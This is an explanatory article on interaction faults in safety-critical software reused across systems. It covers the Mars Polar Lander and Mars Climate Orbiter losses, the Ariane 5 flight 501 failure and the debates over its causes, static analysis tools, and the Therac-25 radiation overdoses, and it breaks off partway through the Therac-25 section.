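# Verifying safety-critical software built from reused components: interaction faults and autonomous weapons

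## Reused components and interaction faults: the basic ideas

Software is safety-critical when its errors can kill people or destroy the equipment it controls. Such software runs rockets, aircraft, radiotherapy machines and weapons, and its developers rarely write all of it from scratch, instead reusing components from earlier products. A component is any separately built part of a system, such as a program, a sensor unit with its own software, or a model trained on data. Reuse means putting an existing component, changed or unchanged, into a system or use it was not built for. Reuse saves money and often works well, but it has also contributed to accidents in which software with a good record in one system caused a disaster in another.

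Those accidents are relevant to autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Anyone who builds one from existing sensors, flight software and recognition models has to show that the parts work together, and a good record for each part is weak evidence of that.

### Specifications, assumptions and contracts

A specification states what a component must do. Suppose a firm builds a warehouse cart that brakes for obstacles, and one routine in its software computes the stopping distance. The cart slows by 100 centimetres per second every second, so from a speed of v centimetres per second it needs v²/200 centimetres to stop. At the cart's top speed of 200 centimetres per second, the routine squares the speed to get 40,000, divides by 200 and correctly returns 200 centimetres. It keeps the squared speed in a 16-bit memory cell,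 which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, so the highest whole-number speed whose square fits is 255 centimetres per second.

The firm then puts the same routine into a faster cart that runs at 300 centimetres per second. The square is now 90,000, so the cell overflows and keeps only the excess over 65,536, which is 24,464. The routine returns a stopping distance of 122 centimetres, but the cart needs 450 to stop. It brakes too late and hits the obstacle at about 256 centimetres per second.

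The limit of 255 is an operating assumption, a condition that a component needs in order to behave correctly. Nobody wrote it down, because the old cart could never reach it. A contract is a written statement of what a component assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Here the contract would be that, given a whole-number speed from 0 to 255 and the stated braking rate, the routine returns the stopping distance to within a centimetre. An engineer on the faster cart who read this would see that 300 exceeds 255 and stop before reusing the routine. Contracts can be written in plain prose or as formulas that a proof-checking program can verify.

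Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification and the system suit the real use. The firm could verify the routine for the old cart by testing it at every whole speed from 0 to 200, and all 201 tests would pass. They would still pass on the day the firm moved the routine to the new cart. The failure was in validation, because nobody asked whether the new cart's speeds would also stay between 0 and 200.

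### Faults without a broken part

An interaction fault is a design fault that shows only when components, or a component and its surroundings, combine in a particular way. It can occur even if each part meets its own specification. Many accidents begin when a part breaks, such as a valve that sticks or a chip that burns out, and engineers guard against this by fitting a spare. A spare does not help with an interaction fault, since a second copy of the cart's routine would also return 122.

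*Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata* (Chen and Motet, 2009) retells an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled two valves, one for the catalyst that fed a reactor and one for the cooling water. If it received any abnormal signal, it was supposed to leave every valve as it was and sound an alarm. One day it had just added catalyst and was beginning to increase the water when a signal arrived that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer froze the valves and sounded the alarm, as specified. The water stayed at a trickle, the reactor overheated, and its contents vented into the air. The low oil was a minor defect that did no harm by itself, but it triggered a sensible general rule, which interrupted two steps that belonged together. To prevent this, Chen and Motet write the missing rule (water must follow catalyst) as a separate formal model and combine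 it with the model of the controller, which removes the dangerous sequence.

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined five losses from the late 1990s. She concluded that in most of them the hardware and software components did what their specifications required, but their combined behaviour was disastrous. She adds that almost all the software-related accidents she knows of happened because software did the wrong thing, not because it stopped running. Five accidents are a small sample, and she chose them because software played a part, so they can't show how common such cases are. They do show that reliability, a property of components, does not guarantee safety, a property of the whole system.

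### Mars Polar Lander

One of the five is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board, and the board identified early shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the craft might tip over, so the software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two touchdown readings in a row as a landing. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and in tests the jolt of unfolding produced false signals that lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Any false signal of 20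 milliseconds or more was certain to register twice.

As a safeguard, the engineers intended the software to use the sensor data only below 40 metres, long after the jolt. But the program had already stored the false landing signal in a variable and never cleared it. At 40 metres it checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "touchdown" position. The sensors were reading correctly by then, so they passed. The program therefore accepted the stored signal and cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

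Earlier missions had run into trouble when the processor's load changed suddenly, so a requirement called for the software to sample the sensors constantly, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere. The system requirements banned using the data at high altitude, but the engineers left that ban out of the software specification. The programmers could therefore meet their specification and still write software that would destroy the lander. The team on the next lander, planned for 2001, corrected the fault with a single line of code that resets the variable.

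There were two earlier chances to catch the fault. Before the landing, a team of JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but they were satisfied after Lockheed Martin, the builder, described how the software was designed and tested. Lockheed Martin had also run a full-scale test of the landing gear. According to Spaceflight Now, Thomas Young, who led a separate review for NASA, told reporters that a wiring error kept the sensors from signaling during that test, and that the company corrected the wiring without repeating the test. The problem surfaced only in January 2000, when the sensors on the similar 2001 lander tripped in four of five leg deployments.

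No flight data can confirm any of this, because the project had saved money by leaving out the equipment that would have sent data during the descent. The board could not rule out other explanations, such as a landing site that the craft could not survive, though it had "little doubt" about the probable cause.

### Five ways reuse goes wrong

Mars Polar Lander failed because information that one group had did not reach another group that needed it. Reuse makes this more likely, since the people who built a component may have left years ago. The problem recurs in five forms.

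A component can stay the same while its environment changes, as with the faster cart. *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) describes how the contractor United Space Alliance adapted aircraft satellite-navigation receivers for spacecraft. The company expected to need little testing because the receivers had a proven record. However, some design problems that never appeared in flights of minutes or hours could appear in much longer space flights. The receivers' documentation explained how they worked but seldom why, and it left out assumptions that would not hold in space. Testing and repairs cost far more than planned. The Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, in 1996, failed after a similar change, when it reused guidance software from Ariane 4 on a different trajectory.

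A designer who reuses software may remove a protection that had been hiding a fault in it. A software error in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine killed patients, and Leveson and Weiss note that the same error had been harmless in the earlier Therac-20. Years of safe service can therefore be due to the protection rather than to correct software.

A function may stay in the code after it is no longer needed. In April 1999 a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage left a Milstar military communications satellite in a useless orbit. The flight software contained a filter for the vehicle's roll rate, meant for the first Milstar satellite. The satellite's manufacturer later found the filter unnecessary, but the programme kept it for "consistency". An engineer entered a wrong constant, which made the filter reduce the roll data to zero, and the stage lost control. Leveson reports that the programme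 office had cut its monitoring of the software by half since 1994, partly because the software was mature and had given no trouble. On launch day the system showed a roll rate of zero when it should have shown the Earth's rotation, but no one was assigned to check for this.

Engineers may also update one piece and miss another that depends on it. The Mars Climate Orbiter reused software from the earlier Mars Global Surveyor, but its thrusters were a different size, so it needed a new thruster equation. The old equation included a factor of about 4.5 that converted imperial units to metric. Leveson and Weiss recount that the factor was not clearly commented and that the developers left it out when they replaced the equation.

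The failure that followed is an example of the fifth form, in which the two sides of an interface interpret the same data differently. The software wrote its thruster file in imperial units, and the trajectory models that used the file treated the numbers as metric. The numbers themselves did not indicate a unit, so nothing caused either program to reject the file. In September 1999 the orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere too low, and NASA lost it.

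### The case for reuse

None of this means that new code is safer. Reusing a working component saves a firm much of the cost of design and testing, and the firm's engineers and operators already know how it behaves. Even JPL's board judged the lander project's policy of using inherited designs and off-the-shelf hardware sound on the whole. New code also has its own faults, which several researchers have counted.

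The best-known defect count comes from the telecom company Ericsson in Norway. In a 2004 study, Parastoo Mohagheghi and colleagues analysed 13,000 trouble reports, the forms on which Ericsson's programmers record defects, to compare the reused and non-reused parts of a large telecom system. Bazilchuk and Mohagheghi, in *The Advantages of Reused Software Components*, report that the reused parts had fewer defects per line of code and changed less between releases. The reused parts also had more than their share of the most severe defects, but fewer of these after delivery, which the researchers attributed to the higher priority given to defects in shared code.

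Later studies also found lower fault density in reused code. Mohagheghi and Conradi found a significant difference in a large telecom product. Gupta, Slyngstad and Conradi compared three releases each of a reusable framework and an application that used it, and found lower defect density in the framework. Devine, Goseva-Popstajanova and colleagues, in *An empirical study of pre-release software faults in an industrial product*, studied four related software-testing tools from Avaya and found the highest fault density in components that only one of the tools used.

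Devine and colleagues also collect older figures. In 25 NASA systems, modules reused word for word had on average 98% fewer faults than new ones, while modules modified before reuse had only 55% fewer. In a second set of NASA projects, the reductions were over 90% and 59%. Much of the benefit disappears once programmers edit the code, and they usually edit it to fit a new environment.

These figures are limited because fault counts record only what went wrong in the systems where the code was used. Anyone counting defects in the cart's braking routine during its years in the slower cart would have found none. The Ericsson and Avaya components belonged to families of similar products planned together. The evidence for that kind of reuse is good, but it is much weaker for a move from aircraft to spacecraft, or from one weapon to another. Savings can also shrink over time. In a well-known experiment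 at NASA's Goddard centre, the next project reused about 70% of the modules, but Leveson and Weiss note that later projects reused so few that the extra cost of making them reusable was never recovered.

### What developers of autonomous systems do

Data on reuse in autonomous systems are scarce, partly because companies keep their methods private. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous, NASA-funded survey of developers and researchers. The survey ran from April to June 2019, before much of the recent growth in machine learning. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the sample used machine learning. Of the respondents who named their industry, 40% worked in space, 16% in aviation and 13% in the military.

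Only about 30 people answered the questions on reuse, so each person accounts for about three percentage points. Of these respondents, 63% worked on projects that reused at least 30% of the code in their autonomous components, and half worked on projects that reused software models to the same extent. With reuse, 63% reported higher productivity and 40% higher quality, but 23% reported lower quality, and only 37% had saved money.

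Only 19% of respondents said they had specifically verified and validated the artifacts they reused, while 56% said they had not and the rest chose "not applicable". Some of those who said no may have relied on tests of the whole system, which can catch an interaction fault if they include the right combination. A quarter of respondents had found bugs that came from reuse, which they attributed to version conflicts, incompatible parts, old bugs left unfixed in the previous release, and adaptations with unintended consequences. When Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues asked what made reuse difficult, respondents most often reported moderate or major trouble with uncertain operating conditions (40%), followed by verifying and validating the reused software (34%).

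## Ariane 5 flight 501: working code on a new trajectory

Ariane 5 was the European Space Agency's heavy rocket, the successor to Ariane 4. It first flew on 4 June 1996 from Kourou in French Guiana. The flight went normally for about half a minute, then the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded at a height of about four kilometres. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French national computing research institute INRIA, put the loss at 1.9 billion French francs, then about 370 million dollars, and a year's delay.

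The agency and its French counterpart, CNES, appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, who presented its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), about six weeks after the launch. The board had far better evidence than the investigators of Mars Polar Lander. Searchers had recovered both of the rocket's guidance units from the mangrove swamp near the launch pad, and the units' memories still held a record of the failure. Engineers also ran the guidance software on the ground with the trajectory from the flight, and it failed in the same way. The board considered the technical causes established beyond reasonable doubt.

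### From an unneeded calculation to a broken rocket

The guidance units were inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's accelerations and rotations and used them to calculate its speed and orientation. They sent these data to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a back-up, ready to take over at once.

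Before launch, an inertial unit works out which way is down and which way is north by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation. This process, called alignment, works only while the rocket stands still, because the software treats any movement as sensor error. After lift-off the results are meaningless. But on Ariane 5 the alignment function was set to run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which happened three seconds before the command to ignite the main engine. Lift-off came about seven seconds after that command, so the function was due to keep running for about 40 seconds of flight.

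One of its results was the horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment remained over time and depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The program calculated the bias as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the bias grew too large to fit.

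The overflow in the previous section's warehouse cart silently produced a wrong number, but the processor in the inertial unit detected its overflow and raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an operation normally. Programmers can write a handler that tells the processor what to do next, but this conversion had none. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, storing a record of the circumstances and shutting down its processor.

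The back-up unit shut down first. The active unit, running the same program on the same motion, followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer should then have switched to the back-up, but the back-up had already stopped. The active unit had put a diagnostic pattern on the data link, and the main computer processed it as flight data showing a large deviation from the planned attitude. The computer therefore swung the nozzles of the two solid boosters, and then that of the main engine, to their extreme positions. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

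### Why the decisions looked reasonable

On the earlier Ariane rockets, the alignment function kept running in flight mode so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown halted in its last seconds. The inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and four seconds later the launch sequence began steps that took several hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two moments and the units were no longer aligned, aligning them again would take 45 minutes or more, which could be long enough to miss a short launch window. The designers let the function run for 50 seconds because the ground equipment needed that long to regain full control. The feature proved useful once, on flight 33 in 1989.

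Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it "for commonality reasons", which the board took to mean that nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. The managers of the Titan programme had kept their unneeded roll filter for a similar reason. The NASA fault counts for edited modules give this caution some support. But the unchanged program still contained the assumption that the rocket would gain horizontal speed as slowly as Ariane 4 did.

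The handler was missing because the designers wanted the inertial unit's computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity, and each protected conversion adds work. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or far from overflowing.

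That conclusion was true for Ariane 4, whose trajectory in the first 40 seconds could not produce a horizontal bias near the limit. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed at several contractual levels to leave the three variables unprotected, but the board found no justification for the choice in the source code. With so many project documents, an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice the reasoning.

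The shutdown rule came from a habit of planning for hardware failures. When a chip burns out, a unit that shuts down does less harm than one that sends bad data, and a healthy spare can replace it. If each of two units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking during a flight, and they break independently, both will break in one flight in a million. A design fault removes that independence, because identical programs that receive the same inputs fail together. This is a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause disables several redundant units.

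The board traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". The supplier had followed its specification, and the result was the "switch-off of two still healthy critical units". Restarting them in flight was not feasible, because attitude is hard to recalculate after a shutdown. The board noted that the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates. The exception arose in a function that had no use in flight, so confining the error to that function would probably have left the guidance working.

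### How the tests missed it

Ariane 5's flight control system went through four levels of testing, from single items of equipment up to the complete system. At each level, engineers were supposed to check what they could not check at the previous level.

The inertial unit passed rigorous equipment tests, some under harsher conditions than engineers expected on Ariane 5, but none of the tests reproduced the new rocket's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, so a tester working from those documents had no reason to try it. The tests verified the unit against its specification, so they could not show that the specification suited the new rocket.

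Engineers can test the unit on the ground by mounting it on a turntable that imitates the rocket's rotations and feeding in accelerometer signals calculated from the predicted flight. The signals have to be artificial because no test bench can reproduce a launcher's acceleration in all three directions. The board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault if the supplier had run it or the customer had required it before accepting the unit. The planned trajectory alone was enough to cause the overflow.

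Engineers had another opportunity to catch the fault at the project's simulation facility, where they ran many closed-loop tests of the complete flight. In a closed-loop test, the component's outputs affect the simulated system, whose response feeds back into the component's inputs. For example, the main computer would command a nozzle to move, the simulation would calculate how the rocket turned, and the computer would receive the new attitude. The engineers simulated the planned trajectory, disturbed trajectories and equipment failures, with much of the real equipment connected. But they replaced the two inertial units with specially written software modules that simulated the units' output without running their actual program, so the faulty conversion never took place.

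The original test plan had included the real units, with artificial signals in place of their gyroscopes and accelerometers. That arrangement would have exercised all of their software. The project dropped it in 1992 for four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified by their own equipment tests.
- The facility's electronics could not produce signals precise enough to test the accuracy of navigation.
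- Engineers can make a software model fail on demand, which they cannot do with real equipment.
- The real units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection between them.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong, because a system test also has to show that the whole system works in its particular application. For that purpose, connecting the real units was worth some loss of accuracy. Engineers could have shown the guidance accuracy separately, by analysis and computer simulation. The board saw "a definite risk" in treating the unit as validated by its own qualification tests or by its use on Ariane 4. Relying on previous use is an argument from service history, the record of a component's past operation, and this record included no flight on an Ariane 5 trajectory.

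Reviewers might have caught what the tests missed. The board noted that reviews in a programme of this size resolve thousands of problems, and that this type of error is hard to spot. But the reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the unit's software and had not realised that the tests could not expose those limits. The board therefore counted the review process as a contributory factor in the failure.

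The inquiry board made 14 recommendations. The most direct was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that the flight does not need. The board also wanted complete closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible before any mission, and sensors that continue to send their best available data after a fault. It wanted specifications and test requirements to include the trajectory. It asked engineers to search the flight software for unstated assumptions about the values that equipment supplies, and to compare these with the restrictions on the equipment's use. Much of this advice reflected the board's view that engineers should assume software is faulty until accepted best practice can show that it is correct, whereas the Ariane engineers had considered it correct until someone showed a fault.

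According to *A Bug and a Crash*, an article from the months before the next planned launch, the project then appointed a "software architect" to oversee more intensive and realistic ground simulation.

### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

Few people disputed the board's account of the events, but software engineers disagreed about the lesson. The best-known dispute began with *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997). Jean-Marc Jézéquel worked at IRISA, a French computing laboratory, and Bertrand Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language in which programmers attach contracts to their code. Both had a method to promote, and Meyer also had a product to promote.

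Jézéquel and Meyer considered it unacceptable that the project had reused a module without a precise specification attached to it, which they called a "reuse specification error". They argued that the module should have carried a precondition, a statement of what must be true before it runs, and proposed one requiring that the horizontal bias not exceed a stated maximum. They did not regard the loss as a case of incompetence or bad management. The engineers had found the conversion risk and had reasons for ignoring it, and a program that checked for every impossible event would get no useful work done.

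They described three ways this could have helped. The computer could check the condition automatically during testing. It could also check it in flight, though they conceded that the limit on processor load would probably have ruled this out. Above all, the condition would have been part of the module's documentation, and any competent quality team would have compared it with the planned use. They concluded that this would "probably" have prevented the crash.

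Ken Garlington, a flight-control software engineer at Lockheed Martin, thought the evidence did not support this. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997) described the steps that would all have had to go right. The programmers would have had to correctly write a condition that they considered almost impossible to violate. Reviewers with the right knowledge would then have had to read it in the source code, although in Garlington's experience senior system engineers often prefer documents in English. They would also have had to give it enough attention among many other conditions, and to know the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the inertial unit's specification did not contain.

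Garlington also found mistakes in the proposed precondition. It tested an integer, but the overflow happened during the conversion of a floating-point number to an integer, so the program would have failed before the check. It set only an upper limit, although a large negative number would overflow too. Garlington added that the right maximum depends on scaling, and gave an example with invented numbers, in which a program maps biases from −25 to 25 onto the whole 16-bit range. An Ariane 4 flight that reached 20 would produce 26,214, which fits, while a bias of 26 would need about 34,000, which does not. The physical limit is then 25, and a programmer who wrote 32,767 into the contract would have stated the wrong condition. The actual program did rescale the bias. *Introduction*, a set of course slides by Miné (2012), reproduces the line of code that shows this.

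The board's findings support each side on different points. Garlington's doubt that the programmers would have thought of the condition is not very convincing, because they had identified this conversion as one of seven at risk. They knew a limit existed but had no required place to record it. The board also criticised the unit's specification for omitting the operating restrictions that followed from its design. It said that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for all mission-critical equipment and "would have served to identify any non-compliance with the trajectory of Ariane 5". Such a declaration is a contract written in prose, so on this point the board's view is close to Jézéquel and Meyer's.

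Jézéquel and Meyer also wrote that the original analysis was right for Ariane 4. Its conclusion was right, but the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to reach it, or had fully worked out what values the bias could take after lift-off. The people who did that analysis might have written the same untested assumption into a contract. Leaving the check on in flight would not have helped, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception.

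They are also too pessimistic about testing. They argued that nobody can test everything and that the only fully realistic test is a launch. This is true in general, but finding this fault did not require an exhaustive search. Garlington preferred an integrated system test, and the board said that including the inertial unit in the system simulations could have revealed the failure. Such a test also does not require anyone to suspect the horizontal bias beforehand, because the simulated flight supplies the trajectory that makes the program fail.

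The two sides moved closer as they argued. Jézéquel gathered the online discussion on a web page and replied there that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. On the same page Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the Ariane software, accepted that complete interface requirements were a good idea but found the case for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". He observed that a disaster of this kind is a chain of events, and that breaking the chain at any point would have prevented it. In 2000 Meyer wrote in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel* that the article had never meant that Eiffel by itself would have avoided the bug.

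### Le Lann's case against blaming software

Le Lann rejected the premise, which the other participants mostly shared, that the software was at fault. In its formal statement of cause, the board blamed "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". Le Lann argued that the programmers had correctly implemented an incomplete specification, and that the faults lay in system engineering, the work of turning a customer's needs into precise specifications for every part.

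If engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit result, the rocket would have crashed in the same way, and an inquiry would have had to call it a hardware design error. Le Lann considered that label as empty as the one actually used. The horizontal bias depends on the rocket's velocity, so its range is set by physics and mission planning, and a programmer can't be expected to guess it. Le Lann added that flight 501 would have failed even if engineers had proved every module correct against its specification. The board's findings support this, because the supplier had built the shutdown as specified and the specification did not include the trajectory.

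Le Lann traced the accident to three gaps in the requirements. Nobody had listed the variables that depend on the rocket's surroundings and asked the mission's planners for their ranges on Ariane 5. The requirements also omitted the conditions under which each task should run, so they did not require the alignment to stop at lift-off. And nobody had stated how an inertial unit might fail. The designers assumed, without stating it, that at most one unit would fail and that a failed unit would stop sending data. Both failed, and the active one sent diagnostic data that the main computer processed as measurements.

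The last gap led Le Lann to criticize identical redundancy. A designer who relies on spare units must either prove that their common design is free of faults or use units with different designs. If the units are identical and there is no proof, any design fault that is triggered disables all of them, as happened on flight 501. Different designs are only a partial remedy, though. Garlington cited Leveson and Knight on common-mode errors among programs written separately for the same task. Two teams working from the Ariane specification would both have lacked the new trajectory, so both could have chosen too small a number format.

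Some of Le Lann's details do not match the board's report. Le Lann wrote that the main computer received the horizontal bias and used it to steer the nozzles. The board described the bias as an internal result of the alignment function, and the diagnostic pattern moved the nozzles. Le Lann also proposed that the main computer compare the outputs of several units and follow the majority. Outvoting f faulty units takes at least 2f + 1 units, so outvoting one takes three. Voting can protect against a single unit that sends nonsense, but three identical units would all have stopped together, and Le Lann acknowledged that extra units would not have saved flight 501.

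The charge that the board overlooked the weakness of identical redundancy is also unfair. The board wrote that losing a software function was hazardous "because the same software runs in both SRI units" (SRI is the French abbreviation for the inertial system). It also recommended that engineers reconsider which components were critical, taking software failures into account. The board's one-sentence statement of cause is narrower than its report, which also criticised the omitted trajectory, the cancelled closed-loop tests and the unclear division of responsibility between partners. These are all system engineering problems in Le Lann's sense.

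The University of Bielefeld's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a collection of material on the accident, calls the argument "compelling" and adds that a graph of the accident's causes supports it. A later article by Le Lann is pointedly titled *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*.

Le Lann's remedy was to specify the whole system precisely and then prove, before anyone builds it, that parts which meet their specifications will together meet the system's requirements. He expected this to make integration much simpler and, in theory, unnecessary. The accident doesn't justify that expectation, because the proof would use whatever ranges of values the engineers supplied, and engineers who saw no important difference between the two rockets could have supplied the Ariane 4 figures. The method would at least force someone to choose a range. Le Lann did not blame the Ariane engineers for working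 without such methods, which had only recently appeared.

### Static analysis after the accident

The accident also led to a different kind of check, static analysis, in which a tool examines a program's text without running it and works out what values each variable could take. Monniaux and Miné (2019), in *Verification of Control System Software*, recount that after the explosion a team at INRIA was commissioned to design an analyser that could detect errors like the one on flight 501. The team's research tool later became PolySpace, a commercial product that MathWorks now owns. Cousot and Cousot (2001), in *Verification of Embedded Software*, report that static analysis of the Ariane program located the origin of the error after the accident.

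The analyser's basic method is arithmetic on ranges. In the cart's braking routine, the squared speed must not exceed 65,535. If the engineer enters a speed range of 0 to 200, the analyser calculates that the square lies between 0 and 40,000, so the result always fits. This calculation covers every speed in the range, whereas tests would have to try each speed to do the same. If the engineer enters 0 to 300, the square can reach 90,000, and the analyser warns of a possible overflow.

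Astrée, a later analyser from French researchers, marks an instruction green if it proves that the instruction can't go wrong, red if it proves that the instruction always goes wrong when it runs, and orange if it can prove neither. The conversion in the cart is green for speeds from 0 to 200, red for 256 to 300, and orange for 0 to 300, because only some of those speeds are safe.

Many orange results are false alarms. To finish in a reasonable time, an analyser has to simplify, and it does so cautiously, by allowing for more values than can occur. If a program subtracts x from itself, where x lies between 0 and 100, the answer is always 0. An analyser that tracks only ranges treats the two x's as separate numbers between 0 and 100, so it calculates that the difference may be anything from −100 to 100. Computability theory shows that no automatic analysis can catch every error in every program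 without ever raising a false alarm.

MathWorks reports in its customer story *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability* that the prime contractor for Ariane 5 used PolySpace on 100,000 lines of Ada code and shortened its development time. But engineers on ESA's ATV, an uncrewed cargo spacecraft, dropped a plan to use the same type of tool on its safety software because the tool raised too many false alarms about floating-point calculations.

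Astrée's developers reduced the false alarms by specialising the tool. It handles control programs without recursion, concurrency or memory allocated while the program runs, and it includes methods for the calculations typical of flight software. Monniaux and Miné report that it analysed the Airbus A380's flight-control code in 14 hours without a false alarm. For the programs it is designed for, Astrée is sound, meaning that it misses no run-time error of the kinds it covers. Run-time errors are illegal operations such as an overflow or a division by zero.

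This guarantee holds only for the input ranges that the user states, and on Ariane 5 people had the range wrong. With no limit on the horizontal velocity, an analyser would have flagged the conversion, but the engineers already knew from their own analysis that it was risky. With the Ariane 4 range, a precise enough analyser would have marked the conversion as safe. To catch the fault, the engineers needed to enter the Ariane 5 trajectory. The tool's main advantage is that repeating the analysis with a new range takes little effort, whereas repeating an argument on paper takes days of expert work.

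Users of Frama-C, a French analyser for C programs, met a similar case. The tool warned that the quotient of two sensor values might overflow when converted to a 16-bit integer. Frama-C's *Public announcements* (2012) recounts that the developers found that the specification limited the sensor values enough to make the conversion safe. The Frama-C team thought it unfair to call this a false alarm, since the information that settled it was not in the source code. A reviewer on Ariane 5 would have faced the same kind of warning, and would have needed to know that the document that seemed to settle it described Ariane 4.

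A tool that looks only for run-time errors would not have flagged several of the faults in the Ariane chain. Running an alignment function in flight is a legal operation, and so is shutting down a processor as the specification requires. The main computer's misreading of the diagnostic pattern also causes no arithmetic error, since almost any string of bits is a valid number. Such a tool would not have detected that the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster figures were in the wrong units either, because they were still valid numbers.

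## Therac-25: reused code after the hardware protections were removed

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its builders reused software from older machines but left out much of the hardware that had kept those machines safe. Ariane 5 also failed because of reused software, which its builders flew on a new trajectory.

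No authority held a formal inquiry, so Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators. They had little direct information about how the manufacturer developed its software and had to infer much of it.

### One machine, two beams

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25. In the early 1970s, AECL built medical accelerators with a French company, CGR. These machines speed up electrons, which can treat shallow tumours directly. For deeper tumours, the electrons strike a target that gives off X-rays.

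X-ray treatment needs an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment does, because the X-rays pass through a cone-shaped filter, the flattener, that evens out the beam and absorbs much of it. In electron mode, magnets sweep the weak beam back and forth to spread it over the treatment area. The Therac-25 held the equipment for both modes on a turntable. The turntable also had a field-light position, with a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, in which the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the strong current might reach a patient while the turntable was in the wrong position.

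AECL and CGR had built two earlier models, the Therac-6, which produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20, which produced X-rays or electrons. Both were based on older CGR machines that hospitals had used without a computer. The companies added one only for convenience and kept the hardware interlocks, devices that block the beam unless the machine is in a safe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and left out some of these interlocks because the software could make the same checks. The machine went on sale in late 1982.

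One programmer wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program. AECL kept that program's structure and some of its subroutines, and reused Therac-20 routines for electron mode. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

### The six overdoses

AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Leveson and Turner report these estimates for the six accidents:

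| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Patient lost a breast and the use of one arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Patient died of cancer in November; the overdose had destroyed her hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Patient survived after surgery and skin grafts |
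| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Patient died of the overdose after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Patient died of the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Patient, who had terminal cancer, died of complications from the overdose in April |

In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, and changed it to "e". When the screen showed that the beam was ready, she turned it on, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose. The machine had only paused, so she pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a minor fault. The patient was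 already getting up to find help when the second beam hit. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

Such messages were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine, could not reproduce the fault, and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second accident happened four days later.

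This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had typed until Malfunction 54 reappeared. They found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the editing had to be quick.

### A race between the operator and the magnets

The Tyler fault was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order or timing of events that the program does not control. The Therac-25 ran several tasks at once, and they exchanged information through shared variables. The fault developed in five steps:

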